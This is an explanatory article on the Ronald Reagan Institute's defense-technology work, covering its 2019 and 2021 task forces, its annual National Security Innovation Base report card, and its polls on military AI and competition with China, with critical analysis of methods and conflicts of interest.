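# The Ronald Reagan Institute on AI, defense technology and competition with China

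## The institute and its task forces on technology and manufacturing

The Ronald Reagan Institute is a policy organization in Washington, D.C., and part of the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation and Institute. Reagan created this nonprofit to carry on his legacy, and it also supports his presidential library and museum in Simi Valley, California. The institute's staff publish reports, commission opinion polls and hold conferences, many of them on defense. They treat artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a source of military strength and a field of competition with China.

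The Washington office dates from 2018. The Reagan Foundation hired Roger Zakheim as the office's first director that April, according to its *Roger Zakheim Joins the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation and Institute* (2018). House Speaker Paul Ryan attacked China and political tribalism at the inaugural event in September, The Washington Times (2018) reported. Rachel Hoff became the first policy director the following January, according to the foundation's *Rachel Hoff Joins the Ronald Reagan Institute* (2019).

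Zakheim still runs the institute. His official profile, the Reagan Institute's *Roger Zakheim*, lists earlier jobs as general counsel and deputy staff director of the House Armed Services Committee, deputy assistant secretary of defense, and a lawyer practicing in government affairs. He also co-founded the Reagan National Defense Forum, a conference held at the library each December. Early on, he said in The Hill's *Keeping Reagan alive in Trump's DC*, "We're not going to be wading in to particular minutia of policy." Within two years, however, the institute was proposing new visa categories and changes to arms-export rules.

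The foundation reported revenue of $37.0 million for the year to September 2023 in its tax return, the Reagan Foundation's *Public Disclosure Copy*. The Reagan Foundation's *2024 Financial Statements* recorded $23.8 million in contributions, another $8.7 million in pledges, and net assets of $429.9 million a year later. These totals cover the museum and education programs as well as the institute, so they don't show what the defense work costs or how much of it defense companies pay for. The Reagan Institute (2026) identified one donor, Mark Solomons of Washington, who endowed its first named chair, in history, civics and statecraft. That chair is in the center for scholarly initiatives, not the defense program.

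### Peace through strength and the National Security Innovation Base

The Reagan Institute's Center for Peace Through Strength handles defense. Its sister centers cover civics and education, freedom and democracy, and scholarship on Reagan. Reagan used the phrase "peace through strength" for a doctrine of deterrence, and the institute describes a strong American military as the best deterrent against aggression. The doctrine assumes that a government is unlikely to start a war it expects to lose, so visible military strength keeps the peace and a shrinking lead endangers it. The White House (2017) used the same phrase as the title for the military part of its National Security Strategy, which sets out the threats an administration sees and how it plans to meet them.

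That strategy also introduced the term "National Security Innovation Base" (NSIB), around which the institute has built its technology work. The White House defined it as "the American network of knowledge, capabilities, and people" that turns ideas into innovations and discoveries into successful products and companies, and that protects the American way of life. It listed universities, the National Laboratories and the private sector as members. The definition appears in the chapter on prosperity rather than the one on defense, and the measures that follow mostly aim to prevent theft: closer review of foreign investment, more counterintelligence, and possible limits on foreign science students from certain countries.

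The contents of the national security innovation base were vague. *A New National Security Innovation Base*, a notice for a discussion at the think tank New America, called the matter "undeveloped". The Reagan Institute's first task force tried to define the base more fully. Its report, *The Contest for Innovation* (2019), added capital, policies and incentives to the definition and made protecting national security the base's purpose. The report's list of participants includes security agencies, government-funded research centers, universities, the large traditional defense contractors (the "primes"), commercial companies, venture capital and the innovation systems of allied countries. Little in an advanced economy seems to fall outside this definition. That breadth suits the argument that everyone must work together, but it makes it difficult to say who is responsible when something goes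 wrong.

The task force treated commercial technology as a military matter because the flow of technology between the military and the civilian economy had reversed. During the Cold War, it argued, the government often developed advanced technology for military use and the civilian economy adopted it later. By 2018 the federal share of American research and development was at its lowest in more than 60 years, and companies with no ties to the military were building many of the technologies most important to it, including AI. Anyone can buy or copy such technology, so rivals get it at about the same time as the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). A military can therefore no longer count on having better technology than its opponent, and has to put the same technology to use faster and more cleverly.

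The institute's later work depends mostly on this last step. If the step is right, the Pentagon's slowness as a buyer is a greater concern than any shortage of ideas in American laboratories.

### The 2019 task force on technology and workforce

The Reagan Institute (2019) set up the Task Force on 21st-Century National Security Technology and Workforce in February 2019 and released the results on December 3. Jim Talent, a former Republican senator from Missouri, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, co-chaired it. The 13 members included two Republicans and two Democrats from the House. They also included the chief executive of the defense manufacturer Textron Systems, the general counsel of the chip designer Qualcomm, and the head of strategy at Anduril Industries, a defense technology start-up. An executive from Shield AI, which makes drones that fly themselves, was one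 of the senior advisers.

They wrote that China wanted to replace the United States as the leading technological power by 2030 and had invested for decades in weapons meant to cancel out America's technical lead. The balance of power in East Asia, they argued, had already shifted far in China's favor. If that continued, deterrence there would probably fail, and Washington would have to choose between accepting aggression and fighting the Chinese military.

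On this account, China relies on "military–civil fusion", in which the state directs companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology so that civilian advances quickly become military ones. The task force also cited forced technology transfer and theft, and put American losses from stolen intellectual property at $400 billion to $600 billion a year. It called those losses provable, which is too strong, because any such total is an estimate and this one comes from a private commission.

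The members were more measured about China's prospects than their opening pages suggest. They cited corruption, a private sector under growing political pressure, and state-owned defense firms with little entrepreneurial culture. They thought China was short of skilled people and vulnerable to supply-chain problems in semiconductors, 5G and AI. They concluded that whether China overtook the United States would depend more on what Americans did than on what China did.

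The task force's report has no chapter on AI. It mentions AI in lists of critical technologies, alongside quantum computing and hypersonic weapons, and in a passage on China's use of facial recognition and data-scraping tools to single out people in Xinjiang for detention. The members wrote that government cannot rely on companies to pay for basic research and early development, but that commercial development of AI "is the exception and not the rule." Although they expected private money to fund AI without government prompting, they asked Congress for a new grant program for basic research that would include it. They wanted safeguards to keep critical technologies "secure and reliable", but did not discuss what would make an AI system reliable enough for combat or how much autonomy a weapon should have. They also did not consider whether China might respond to an American buildup with a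 larger one of its own, which is the standard objection to peace through strength.

The task force recommended that Congress create a National Security Innovation Committee, chaired by the Pentagon, with members from Commerce, State, Treasury and the White House. The committee would name the critical technologies and, each year, submit a single budget analysis and report on the health of the National Security Innovation Base (NSIB). The task force also proposed a civilian "STEM Corps", modeled on military officer training and the National Guard, that would pay full tuition at public universities for students in security-related science and engineering fields. Graduates would owe several years of service, either full-time in government or as reservists for two days a month and 14 days each summer. The task force did not give a cost or a number of students for the program.

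The task force proposed a "National Security Innovation Base Visa" to bring in or keep vetted foreign specialists in AI, cybersecurity and similar fields. It also proposed banning student and exchange visas for anyone affiliated with institutions on a public list of technology thieves and organizations directed by Chinese military or intelligence services. It recommended a new partnership with allies, with lighter regulation, and asked Congress to consider extending Canada's exemption from American arms-export licensing to Britain and Australia.

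The task force recommended that the Pentagon itself write "fewer, larger checks" to new companies and award them programs of record, meaning weapons or systems with their own approved line in the Pentagon's long-term budget. Its reasoning was that a small research contract funds a start-up for a few months but does not persuade venture funds that the military will ever buy in quantity. The task force also wanted steadier and larger funding for the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms.

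Some of these recommendations would benefit companies represented on the task force. Anduril and Shield AI were seeking the kind of contract that the task force wanted the Pentagon to award, and Qualcomm, a large licensor of patents, had reason to welcome the call for stronger patent protection. Without such members, the panel would have known less about why start-ups fail at the Pentagon. It also heard the Pentagon's side in briefings from Ellen Lord, then the under secretary in charge of its purchasing, and Frank Kendall, who had earlier held the equivalent post. Still, the recommendations on purchasing are best read as informed testimony from interested parties. The task force did not compare programs that had tried larger awards with programs that had not.

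### The 2021 task force on manufacturing

Two years later, the institute turned from invention to manufacturing. The Reagan Institute (2021) released the findings of its Task Force on National Security and U.S. Manufacturing Competitiveness on November 16, 2021. The co-chairs were Marillyn Hewson, former chief executive of Lockheed Martin, and David McCormick, then chief executive of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. The members came from a wider range of business than before, with executives from Walmart, Johnson & Johnson and Boeing, and again included House members from both parties.

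The Reagan Institute task force's *A Manufacturing Renaissance* (2021) described China as ahead in shipbuilding, land-based conventional missiles and integrated air defense, and as controlling 90 percent of the rare-earth elements needed for many weapons. The United States had lost nearly 70,000 small and mid-sized manufacturers between 1998 and 2017, and some weapons parts came from a single small supplier that depended on irregular orders. On a World Economic Forum list of 90 model digital factories, 28 were in China and nine in the United States. The worry is that a country may design the best systems but be unable to build enough of them in a war.

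The task force wrote little about AI, although one of its senior advisers, Yll Bajraktari, had been executive director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. It named AI as one topic for talks among allied governments, and otherwise wrote about factory automation and digital design. Both reports predate ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022, so the AI they cover is the kind used in facial recognition and self-flying aircraft.

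The task force made four main proposals:

- Open federal education grants to job training that employers provide, with manufacturers paying for 500,000 new graduates of trade schools and apprenticeships over ten years.
- Create a public body, or expand an existing one, to lend cheaply to manufacturers in industries critical to security. Germany's state development bank KfW was one model.
- Update the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that lets a president put defense orders first and finance production, so that it also covers fast permits, training and visas for skilled workers.
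- Set up a forum joining the G7 countries with the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) to coordinate on technology standards, supply chains, export controls and AI.

Unlike its predecessor, this task force set targets that outsiders could check, such as 2 million new or retrained workers in strategic industries and 35,000 new small manufacturers, both by 2030. It relied heavily on McKinsey for its evidence. A senior partner at the firm was a member, two more McKinsey employees were advisers, and McKinsey chose the 16 strategic industries. The most alarming forecast is that by 2030 the country would be losing about 2 million jobs and $700 billion of output a year. The footnote supporting it reads, in full, "McKinsey & Company economic modeling," so readers can't see the assumptions they would need to judge the forecast.

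As of October 2025, the Reagan Foundation's online list of programs included these two task forces but none on AI. The institute instead turned the 2019 effort into a standing program in 2022, according to its *NSIB 2023 Report Card* (2023), and has graded the innovation base every year since. The task force had wanted a government committee to make this annual assessment.

### What became of the recommendations

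Defense News' *Here are five ambitious steps to grow the defense innovation base* (2019) reports that when the 2019 report came out, Zakheim told reporters the institute would spend a year trying to "move the ball" on as many recommendations as possible. The institute could reach Congress through four House members who had worked on the report, and Talent testified before a House Armed Services task force, according to the Reagan Institute's *Task Force on Technology and Workforce*. The page also lists articles, podcasts and a book by one of the members as results, but no statute.

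The arms-export exemption is the recommendation with the clearest outcome. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations require a license for most transfers of military technology, even to close allies. The Reagan Institute's task force heard that British businesses spent more than $500 million a year complying with American requirements, especially trade controls. It asked Congress in 2019 to consider exempting Britain and Australia, and the 2021 task force repeated the request. Congress provided for an exemption for both countries in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, and the State Department put the exemption into effect in September 2024.

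The task force got what it asked for, nearly five years later, but the idea did not originate with it. Congress had already put both countries into a common defense industrial base with the United States and Canada in a law for fiscal year 2017. William Greenwalt of the Atlantic Council, one of the task force's senior advisers, published a paper on integrating those industries in April 2019, eight months before the task force reported. Defense officials from the British and Australian embassies briefed the task force, and their governments had good reason to lobby other offices too. In September 2021 the three countries announced AUKUS, a pact on nuclear-powered submarines and advanced military technology, which the old licensing rules would have hampered. AUKUS is a likelier cause of the change than the task force, which was one of several advocates that kept the proposal under discussion.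 There is no evidence that the eventual law would have come later or looked different without the task force.

The visa proposal has fared worse. The 2021 task force repeated it and expanded it to cover manufacturing. In 2025 the institute was still appealing to Congress, but now for a program to reissue more than 100,000 unused green cards left over after the pandemic, Agarwal reports in *Reagan Institute Gives America's National Security Innovation Ecosystem Mixed Grades*. This was a more modest request than a separate visa category because Congress had already authorized the green cards.

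It would be even harder to assign credit for anything in the manufacturing report. The institute's task force acknowledged in the report that its proposals might overlap with those of other bodies, and added in a note that a House task force on defense supply chains had run at the same time with some of the same people. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had already introduced a bill for an Industrial Finance Corporation in August 2021, three months before the institute's task force recommended a public lender of much the same design.

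## The annual report card on defense innovation

The Reagan Institute has published its report card on the National Security Innovation Base (NSIB) every March since 2023. It released the fourth edition (Reagan Institute, 2026) on March 11, 2026, a day before the NSIB Summit, the Washington conference where it presents the grades.

### How the institute arrives at a grade

The Reagan Institute's 2026 *NSIB Report Card* has ten indicators. Three cover results: whether new technology reaches the armed forces, how good American research is, and what the wider economy and government gain. The other seven cover inputs, such as clear demand from the government, capital, factories and skilled people.

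Each indicator has two or three criteria, written as statements that would be true of a healthy system. The consulting firm McKinsey & Company supplies the data, which the institute calls the "fact base". The data come from federal contract records, Congress's auditor the Government Accountability Office (GAO), trade associations, think tanks, company announcements and the press. The card lists these facts under each criterion, marks them as favorable or unfavorable, and gives the criterion a letter grade. Each indicator also gets an overall grade, but the innovation base as a whole does not.

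An A means performance that is the best in the world and lives up to American potential. A B means several strengths with room for growth, and a C means weaknesses with a flat or declining trend. A D means major vulnerabilities that significantly undermine the innovation base, and an F means a catastrophic weakness.

The institute calls its approach "structured, repeatable" and follows the same steps each year. But it publishes no formula, weights or thresholds, so an outsider with the same facts could not work out the grades. It calls the grades "holistic" and says they combine numbers with qualitative analysis. Where it considers a comparison appropriate, it measures performance against American potential, other countries, or both, so a C for alliances and a C for laboratories may reflect different standards. The Reagan Institute's *National Security Innovation Base Report Card* (2024)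 added the rule that an indicator's grade may fall simply because little has changed.

Most of the judgment goes into grading the criteria. For all ten indicators in 2026, a plain average of the criterion grades is within one step of the overall grade, counting each step on the letter scale as one point. Outsiders cannot check why a given list of good and bad facts earns a B rather than a C+.

The figures also change between editions, which makes trends hard to trust. The Reagan Institute's *National Security Innovation Base Report Card* (2023) put the average time to deliver a major weapons program at about seven years. The *NSIB Report Card* (2025) put it at ten years in one place and gave 16 years for any new operational capability in another. The 2026 figure is nearly 12 years. The 2025 edition put AI's share of defense technology venture capital in 2024 at 55 percent, while the 2026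 edition put it at 72 percent for the same year. These differences probably come from changes in source or definition.

### The grades

The table has the overall grades from all four editions. A "step" is the distance between neighboring grades, such as B- and B.

| Indicator | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Modernization | C | D | D | D | Down 3 steps |
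| Innovation Leadership | A- | A- | A- | B+ | Down 1 |
| Pull-Through for Broader National Priorities | B- | B | B | B | Up 1 |
| Customer Clarity | D | D | D+ | B- | Up 5 |
| Innovation Capital | B- | B | B+ | B+ | Up 2 |
| Private Sector Innovator Base | B | B | B+ | A- | Up 2 |
| Public/Civil Innovation Base | B- | C+ | C | C- | Down 3 |
| Manufacturing Capacity and Industrial Base | – | – | D | D+ | Up 1 since 2025 |
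| International Alliances and Partnerships | C- | C | C | C- | None |
| Talent Base | D+ | D | C- | D+ | None |

Manufacturing replaced an earlier indicator, Government Alignment, which tracked how well federal, state and local efforts fit together. Ratings for private companies and their investors have risen since 2023, while those for public laboratories and universities have fallen every year.

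### Clear demand, slow delivery

Customer Clarity rose from D+ to B- in 2026, the largest one-year change for any indicator so far. The indicator covers whether the government makes its technology priorities clear, funds them, and has fast ways to buy. These three criteria earned B, F- and C- in 2025 and B+, B and C+ in 2026, so most of the rise came from funding.

Funding had been the lowest-graded criterion on the card. It started with an F in 2023. Inside Defense reported in 2024 that the institute had lowered the grade to an F-, which its own scale doesn't include, because of dysfunction in Congress. The grade remained an F- in 2025.

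The criterion is "sufficient and stable funding", and the case for a B rested mostly on new money. Congress had added $150 billion for defense outside the regular budget, and the Pentagon had signed agreements of up to seven years with missile makers. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had roughly quadrupled the money it committed, to $170 million, and had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Reagan Institute also recorded a 43-day government shutdown, late budgets in 14 of the past 15 years, and a 2026 budget request without the usual multi-year spending plan. The new money helps show that funding was sufficient, but a year with such a long shutdown is poor evidence that it was stable.

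Rachel Hoff, the institute's policy director, told reporters that the B- "factors the stated intent, from acquisition reform to policy changes," according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Policy Reforms Boost Innovation Base, Report Finds* (2026). She added that it also reflected 2026 appropriations and signals about 2027. One of those signals was a call for a $1.5 trillion defense budget, which Congress had not passed. A new policy can therefore raise the grade before the military receives anything. That is defensible for a measure of demand, because companies invest based on expectations, but it means the B- is partly a forecast.

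Defense Modernization, which covers what the military actually receives, stayed at D for the third year. Major programs now take about 18 months longer to deliver a first capability than before. The Army canceled the M10 Booker combat vehicle after spending more than $1.1 billion on it. The average delay in delivering F-35 fighters with the latest upgrade grew from 61 days in 2023 to 238 in 2024. The Reagan Institute counted as progress an attack drone that went from concept to use in under 18 months, seven priority AI projects, and GenAI.mil, which gives more than 3 million military personnel access to commercial AI models. The number of people with access is a weak measure of modernization because it doesn't show how many use the system or whether it improves their work.

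Both grades could be right. If a program takes 12 years, a reform announced in 2025 cannot show up in finished weapons by March 2026, so the D does not prove that the reforms failed. But the institute was also hopeful in 2024, when its report card described "green shoots" in the government's demand for innovation. That edition called 2024 a likely test of whether action would match rhetoric, and the modernization grade stayed at D the next year.

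The Reagan Institute's *Program and Panel Summaries* describes a panel on the grades that Hoff moderated at the summit. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota said the military had earned its D, even though some programs were on time and on budget. Doug Philippone, an investor at Snowpoint Ventures, said the government had become a better customer but was still slow to carry out its plans, partly because it can't easily move money from old programs to new ones. Christopher Grady, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said an A would require a shift from "just-in-time" to "just-in-case" supply. Philippone advises on the card, and another panelist, Christian Rodriguez, is a McKinsey partner, so some of the people reviewing the grades had helped to produce them.

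Rodriguez offered a useful correction to the card's main chart, which shows 15 leading defense technology companies receiving less than 1 percent of Pentagon contract dollars. That figure includes only contracts the companies hold directly, and it would be higher if it included their work as subcontractors or counted commercial technology firms.

### From AI measurements to a B+

Innovation Leadership is the category most relevant to AI. In 2026 its grade fell for the first time, from A- to B+. One criterion is American leadership in new knowledge and technical standards. The other is whether the United States exports more knowledge than it imports, judged by citations and university rankings.

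Under the first criterion, the Reagan Institute cited Stanford University's count of 40 notable AI models from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. It said the performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9.3 percent in 2024 to 1.7 percent in 2025. It also cited a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, in which 60 percent of employees in China used AI every week, compared with 37 percent in the United States. Among other technologies, the institute judged the United States ahead overall in quantum computing and reported that China held 6,001 patents in 6G wireless to America's 3,909.

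The evidence on research was worse for the United States. Eight of the top ten institutions in the Nature Index, a ranking by papers in leading science journals, were Chinese. A list of the world's top 100 universities included 42 from China and 36 from the United States. However, American companies held six of the top ten places for corporate research.

The two criteria earned a B and a B+, compared with a B and an A in 2025. The facts support a lower grade than before, but they don't show how much lower it should be.

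Stanford published its figures in April 2025, 11 months before the card came out, so they also miss nearly a year of new models in a fast-moving field. The American count fell from 61 in the previous edition to 40, while China's stayed at 15. The institute treated the American lead as a strength in both years and did not discuss the fall. A count of models is a poor measure of leadership, because one very capable model can matter more than ten ordinary ones.

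### China and computing power

The Reagan Institute wrote that China "is rapidly closing the gap in critical areas", including AI. It cited model quality, research and adoption as evidence, but said little about computing power, which developers need a lot of to train and run AI. It counted 175 American supercomputers and 47 Chinese ones on a world ranking, and noted that China has been taking part less in such rankings. The 2025 edition had put the Chinese number at zero. The Institute also wrote that American hardware powers more than 90 percent of Chinese large language models.

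The research group Epoch AI has measured the computing gap more directly. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. Using satellite images and public documents, they estimated that it had roughly 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimated that the Chinese site's capacity equaled about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard AI processor, and projected 141,000 by early 2028.

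Comparing one pair of buildings can be misleading, since a country might spread its chips over many smaller sites, but the gap in chip production is also wide. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

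Huawei's output understates the computing power available to Chinese developers, because nearly all their models run on American hardware, by the institute's figure. Still, these estimates are hard to reconcile with a general claim that China is rapidly closing the gap in AI. Chinese developers have come close in model performance, but China remains far behind in making chips. If chips are China's main constraint, export controls on chips and chipmaking tools deserve more attention than a comparison of papers and patents would suggest.

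### Research money and talent

Venture investment in defense technology rose 83 percent in 2025 to $56 billion, or $96 billion including OpenAI. AI and related companies took 82 percent of the total. Seed funding, the first money a start-up raises, fell by 58 percent, so investors are mostly backing companies that already exist.

Public research is weaker. The Reagan Institute estimated federal research and development at $197 billion in fiscal 2025, a 1 percent decline after inflation. It expected the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research at universities, to fall by 3.4 percent in 2026, far less than the proposed 57 percent. America's lead over China in government research spending has shrunk from 66 percent in 2010 to 15 percent. The institute doubts that private investors will make up for cuts to basic research, because they prefer technology that is nearly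 ready to sell.

The Talent Base grade fell from C- to D+, with a D- for attracting and keeping foreign specialists. The number of top researchers at American universities dropped from 36,599 in 2020 to 31,781 in 2024, while China's nearly doubled to 32,511. Approvals for new H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, fell by 19 percent in 2025. In one survey, about 60 percent of the foreign AI PhDs named visa problems as their main reason for leaving the United States. The institute called the new limits on recruiting foreign scientists and engineers part of an "existential risk" to production and innovation.

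### What the institute recommends

Despite that language, none of the institute's seven recommendations for 2026 deals with immigration. The 2025 edition had proposed reissuing unused green cards. Agarwal's *Latest Reagan Institute Report Card Finds Public Investments in R&D, Basic Science* presents easier visa rules as a recommendation, but the card lists them only among developments to watch for. None of the recommendations calls for more money for basic research either. Instead, the institute wants to review military laboratories and federally funded research centers to move them toward work the commercial market neglects.

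The report card's leading proposal is the advance market commitment, in which the government promises to buy a product in the future if it meets a stated military need. Yearly budgets give a small company little reason to build capacity for orders that may never come. With the promise, a supplier can borrow money, build a factory and train workers before it has an ordinary contract. Eric Snelgrove, the outside expert on the report card team, told GovCIO Media that the Pentagon already has the authority to do this but has not used it at scale. The report card still recommends that Congress provide clear legal authority and more flexible funding.

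The institute did not discuss the main drawback, which is that the government takes on risk that investors would otherwise carry. That seems reasonable for missiles, where the need is known and designs last for decades, but riskier for AI software, which may be out of date before the commitment ends.

The only recommendation devoted to AI concerns "edge AI", which runs on the drone or vehicle itself instead of in a distant data center. The institute argued that the Pentagon has put too much of its AI money into systems that need a working network, which an enemy would try to cut. It asked for more resources for AI that works without a network, but did not specify an amount or a test of reliability.

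The other four recommendations are:

- a faster, partly AI-assisted process for selling arms to allies;
- a national network of secure facilities that companies can share for classified work;
- commercial software that lets Congress and the Pentagon see the same budget and program data;
- paid apprenticeships in defense manufacturing.

### Interested parties among the advisers

The report card has an advisory board of 24 people. Eleven work for defense or technology companies, including Trae Stephens, co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril; Matt Tait, chief executive of the contractor MANTECH; and Samantha Clark of the data company Palantir. Six come from investment firms. Others represent the aerospace industry's trade association, McKinsey and the Association of American Universities. Eric Edelman, from a defense think tank, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, served on earlier boards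 but not this one.

According to the Reagan Institute, the advisers gave "input and feedback to shape the assessment, findings, and recommendations". This input covered the grades but was not a vote on them. The institute describes the board as bipartisan and drawn from several sectors, and says it also interviewed current and former leaders in government and business. McKinsey's *The state of US national security innovation* (2026) calls the card "an authoritative benchmark", but McKinsey supplied the data and is therefore praising its own work.

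The conflict of interest matters most in the grade for the Private Sector Innovator Base, which rose to A-. Contract awards to 15 leading defense technology companies grew by 16 percent in fiscal 2025, but total Pentagon contract spending also grew, and their share stayed at about 0.8 percent. The doubling that the institute highlights had happened a year earlier. SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril took 84 percent of the money, and two of the three have people on the board. Much of the remaining case for an A- rests on investors' high valuations of such companies and the companies' own spending on research. Those valuations may reflect real ability, or only hope of future contracts.

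Several recommendations would also help the advisers' employers. Palantir and Govini, whose chief executive is on the board, sell the kind of software the institute wants Congress and the Pentagon to adopt. Advance commitments would help almost any young weapons company.

Some evidence counts against the idea that the report card simply serves its advisers' interests. Manufacturing, which is largely the work of private companies, got a D+, and the institute criticized the big contractors for increasing their research spending more slowly than American industry as a whole. The universities' representative did not win a recommendation for more research funding. The D for modernization rests partly on GAO audits, which readers can check and the advisers had no part in, so it deserves more confidence than the A- for private companies or the B- for clear demand.

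## What the institute's polls ask Americans about AI and China

The report card reflects the judgment of insiders. The institute also sponsors the Reagan National Defense Survey, a national poll of public opinion on defense and foreign policy. It began the survey in 2018 and now releases it shortly before its December forum. Most of the survey's known questions about military AI date from 2023 and 2025.

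### How the survey works

The Democratic firm Beacon Research and the Republican firm Shaw & Company Research run the poll together. Pairing them helps guard against questions that favor one party, but works less well against questions that favor a stronger military, which many people in both parties want. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) lists a 15-member advisory board. Most members come from think tanks, but the board also includes Greg Little of Palantir and Eric Fanning, who heads the aerospace industry's trade association.

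The pollsters' memo, *2025 Annual Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation & Institute National Defense Survey* (Anderson, Shaw and Classen, 2025), describes their method. Between October 23 and November 3, 2025, they interviewed 984 adults by telephone and 1,523 online. The telephone group is a probability sample, meaning that the people called were randomly selected, but the online group is not. The pollsters weighted the answers to match census figures for age, gender, race, region and education. They then adjusted the online group to match the telephone group in certain attitudes as well as in demographics.

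The reported margin of error is 1.96 points for the full sample of 2,507 respondents. Many questions went to only half the respondents (a "split sample"), which allows more questions but widens the margin for those questions to 2.77 points.

A change between two years has a larger margin than either poll alone, because both polls contain error. The combined margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins:

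- full sample: √(1.96² + 1.96²) ≈ 2.8 points
- split sample: √(2.77² + 2.77²) ≈ 3.9 points

A change of more than about 3 points on a question put to every respondent, or about 4 points on a split-sample question, is unlikely to be due to sampling error. These thresholds apply to answers near 50 percent and are slightly lower for rarer answers.

The published margins of error are probably too small. They exactly match the textbook formula for a simple random sample of the same size, which doesn't account for weighting or for the three-fifths of respondents who came from an online group that was not randomly selected. A change of 4 or 5 points therefore calls for some caution. The method has been steady, though. The Reagan Institute's *2023 National Defense Survey* (2023) had 2,506 respondents and its *2024 National Defense Survey* (2024) had 2,510, with much the same mix of telephone and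 online interviews.

The institute has also run a summer survey since 2023. Shaw, Anderson and Classen (2026), in *Results from the Reagan Institute Summer Survey*, described it as a poll on broad foreign policy attitudes, while the autumn survey goes deeper into defense. The 2026 edition had 1,254 respondents (Reagan Institute, *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes*, 2026), so its margin of error is about the same as for half the autumn sample. The full summer report (Reagan Institute, 2026) has a section on China and Taiwan but none on AI.

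### Support for military AI

In 2023 the pollsters told respondents, "At present, the military spends roughly 1% of its budget on artificial intelligence," and asked whether they favored an increase. Fifty-two percent did and 32 percent did not. The pollsters then gave the argument that AI could provide "life-saving safety to soldiers" and improve decisions, and the opposing argument that it raised ethical concerns and might have unpredictable consequences. The result was again 52 to 32.

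The Reagan Institute's *Reagan National Defense Survey* (2023), the written report on that year's poll, said that majorities in each party favored more AI spending. In the same poll, 77 percent wanted to increase military spending in general. Support for more AI spending was a good deal lower, even after respondents heard how small AI's share was.

The pollsters also asked whether "more integration of AI into our military systems" was a good idea or a bad idea, or whether it was too soon to say. Only 20 percent called it a good idea. The pollsters asked again after telling respondents that military experts believe AI "can provide a strategic advantage over China", and a third time after telling them that US military policy "often requires safeguards", such as human oversight to prevent uncontrolled actions, especially in lethal situations.

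The pollsters did not repeat these three questions in 2024, but they did in 2025. The Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), which gives the full results for that autumn, has both years:

| Information given first | Year | Good idea | Bad idea | Too soon to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2023 | 20% | 27% | 49% |
| None | 2025 | 27% | 24% | 47% |
| Experts see an advantage over China | 2023 | 29% | 19% | 47% |
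| Experts see an advantage over China | 2025 | 38% | 20% | 39% |
| Policy often requires safeguards | 2023 | 28% | 21% | 47% |
| Policy often requires safeguards | 2025 | 39% | 21% | 38% |

Support rose by 7 to 11 points over the two years on all three versions, well beyond sampling error, while opposition barely changed. Before hearing any argument, almost half of respondents still thought it was too soon to judge, even though the military had been adopting AI throughout that time. The 2023 report and the 2025 memo don't break down the answers to these questions by party.

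### How much the wording matters

In the institute's 2023 survey, 52 percent of respondents favored spending more on military AI, while 20 percent thought more of it was a good idea. The answer choices probably explain the gap, since both figures come from the same survey, with the same public mood and polling method. The spending question had no "too soon to say" option, so people with doubts had to choose a side or volunteer that they didn't know. Half of respondents chose that option when the other question offered it. The mention of 1 percent may also have made an increase seem modest. The institute highlighted support for AI spending in the introduction to its 2023 report, but it summarized the results better further inside, where it wrote that Americans "are unsure about military applications for this technology".

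Mentioning China raised support by 9 points in 2023 and by 11 in 2025. In 2023 the gain came mostly from "bad idea", which fell by 8 points, and in 2025 mostly from "too soon to say", which also fell by 8. These are net changes, so some people may have moved in other directions.

Respondents heard an argument for military AI from "military experts" and none against it. On spending, they heard both sides and the totals did not change. This suggests that the one-sided argument may have shifted opinion on military AI, though the two questions differ in other ways. The pollsters acknowledged in the title of their 2023 slide on the subject that skepticism "moderates when framed as an advantage over China".

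The safeguards question is harder to interpret. Anderson and colleagues wrote that opinions "do not change" when respondents learn about human oversight, since support rose only from 38 to 39 percent. But the same people had just heard the argument about China. Those open to persuasion may already have changed their minds, and others may have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier answers. To isolate the effect of safeguards, the pollsters would have to tell some respondents about them without mentioning China first. They already divide the sample in half to fit in more questions, so they could test this without extra interviews.

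The institute uses the same technique for policies it has recommended. In 2023, after the pollsters told respondents that the military and defense companies believed they needed more skilled immigrants, 62 percent supported admitting more. Of the three arguments the pollsters then tested for doing so, the most persuasive was that these people would otherwise go to China or Russia. Only 21 percent of the public had heard much about AUKUS, the pact with Britain and Australia. After the pollsters explained it, 58 percent supported easing the export rules that the institute's task forces had wanted to change. Such results help someone planning a campaign see which arguments work, but they are a poor guide to what people thought before the interview.

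### Who Americans think is ahead in AI

The institute has two questions on how good American AI is, both of which it also asked in 2024. In one, respondents rate American development and production of AI as "best in the world", "one of the best" or neither. In 2023, 16 percent chose "best in the world", almost the same as in February 2021. The share rose to 24 percent in 2024 and stayed there in 2025, when another 52 percent said "one of the best".

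The other question is a direct comparison with China:

| AI superiority | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 34% | 30% |
| About equal | 30% | 32% | 33% |
| China | 29% | 25% | 29% |
| Don't know | 15% | 10% | 8% |

The two sets of answers are compatible, because a country can be one of the best and still have an equal. The rise in American confidence between 2023 and 2024 is probably real, but the decline in 2025 is about as large as sampling error alone could produce.

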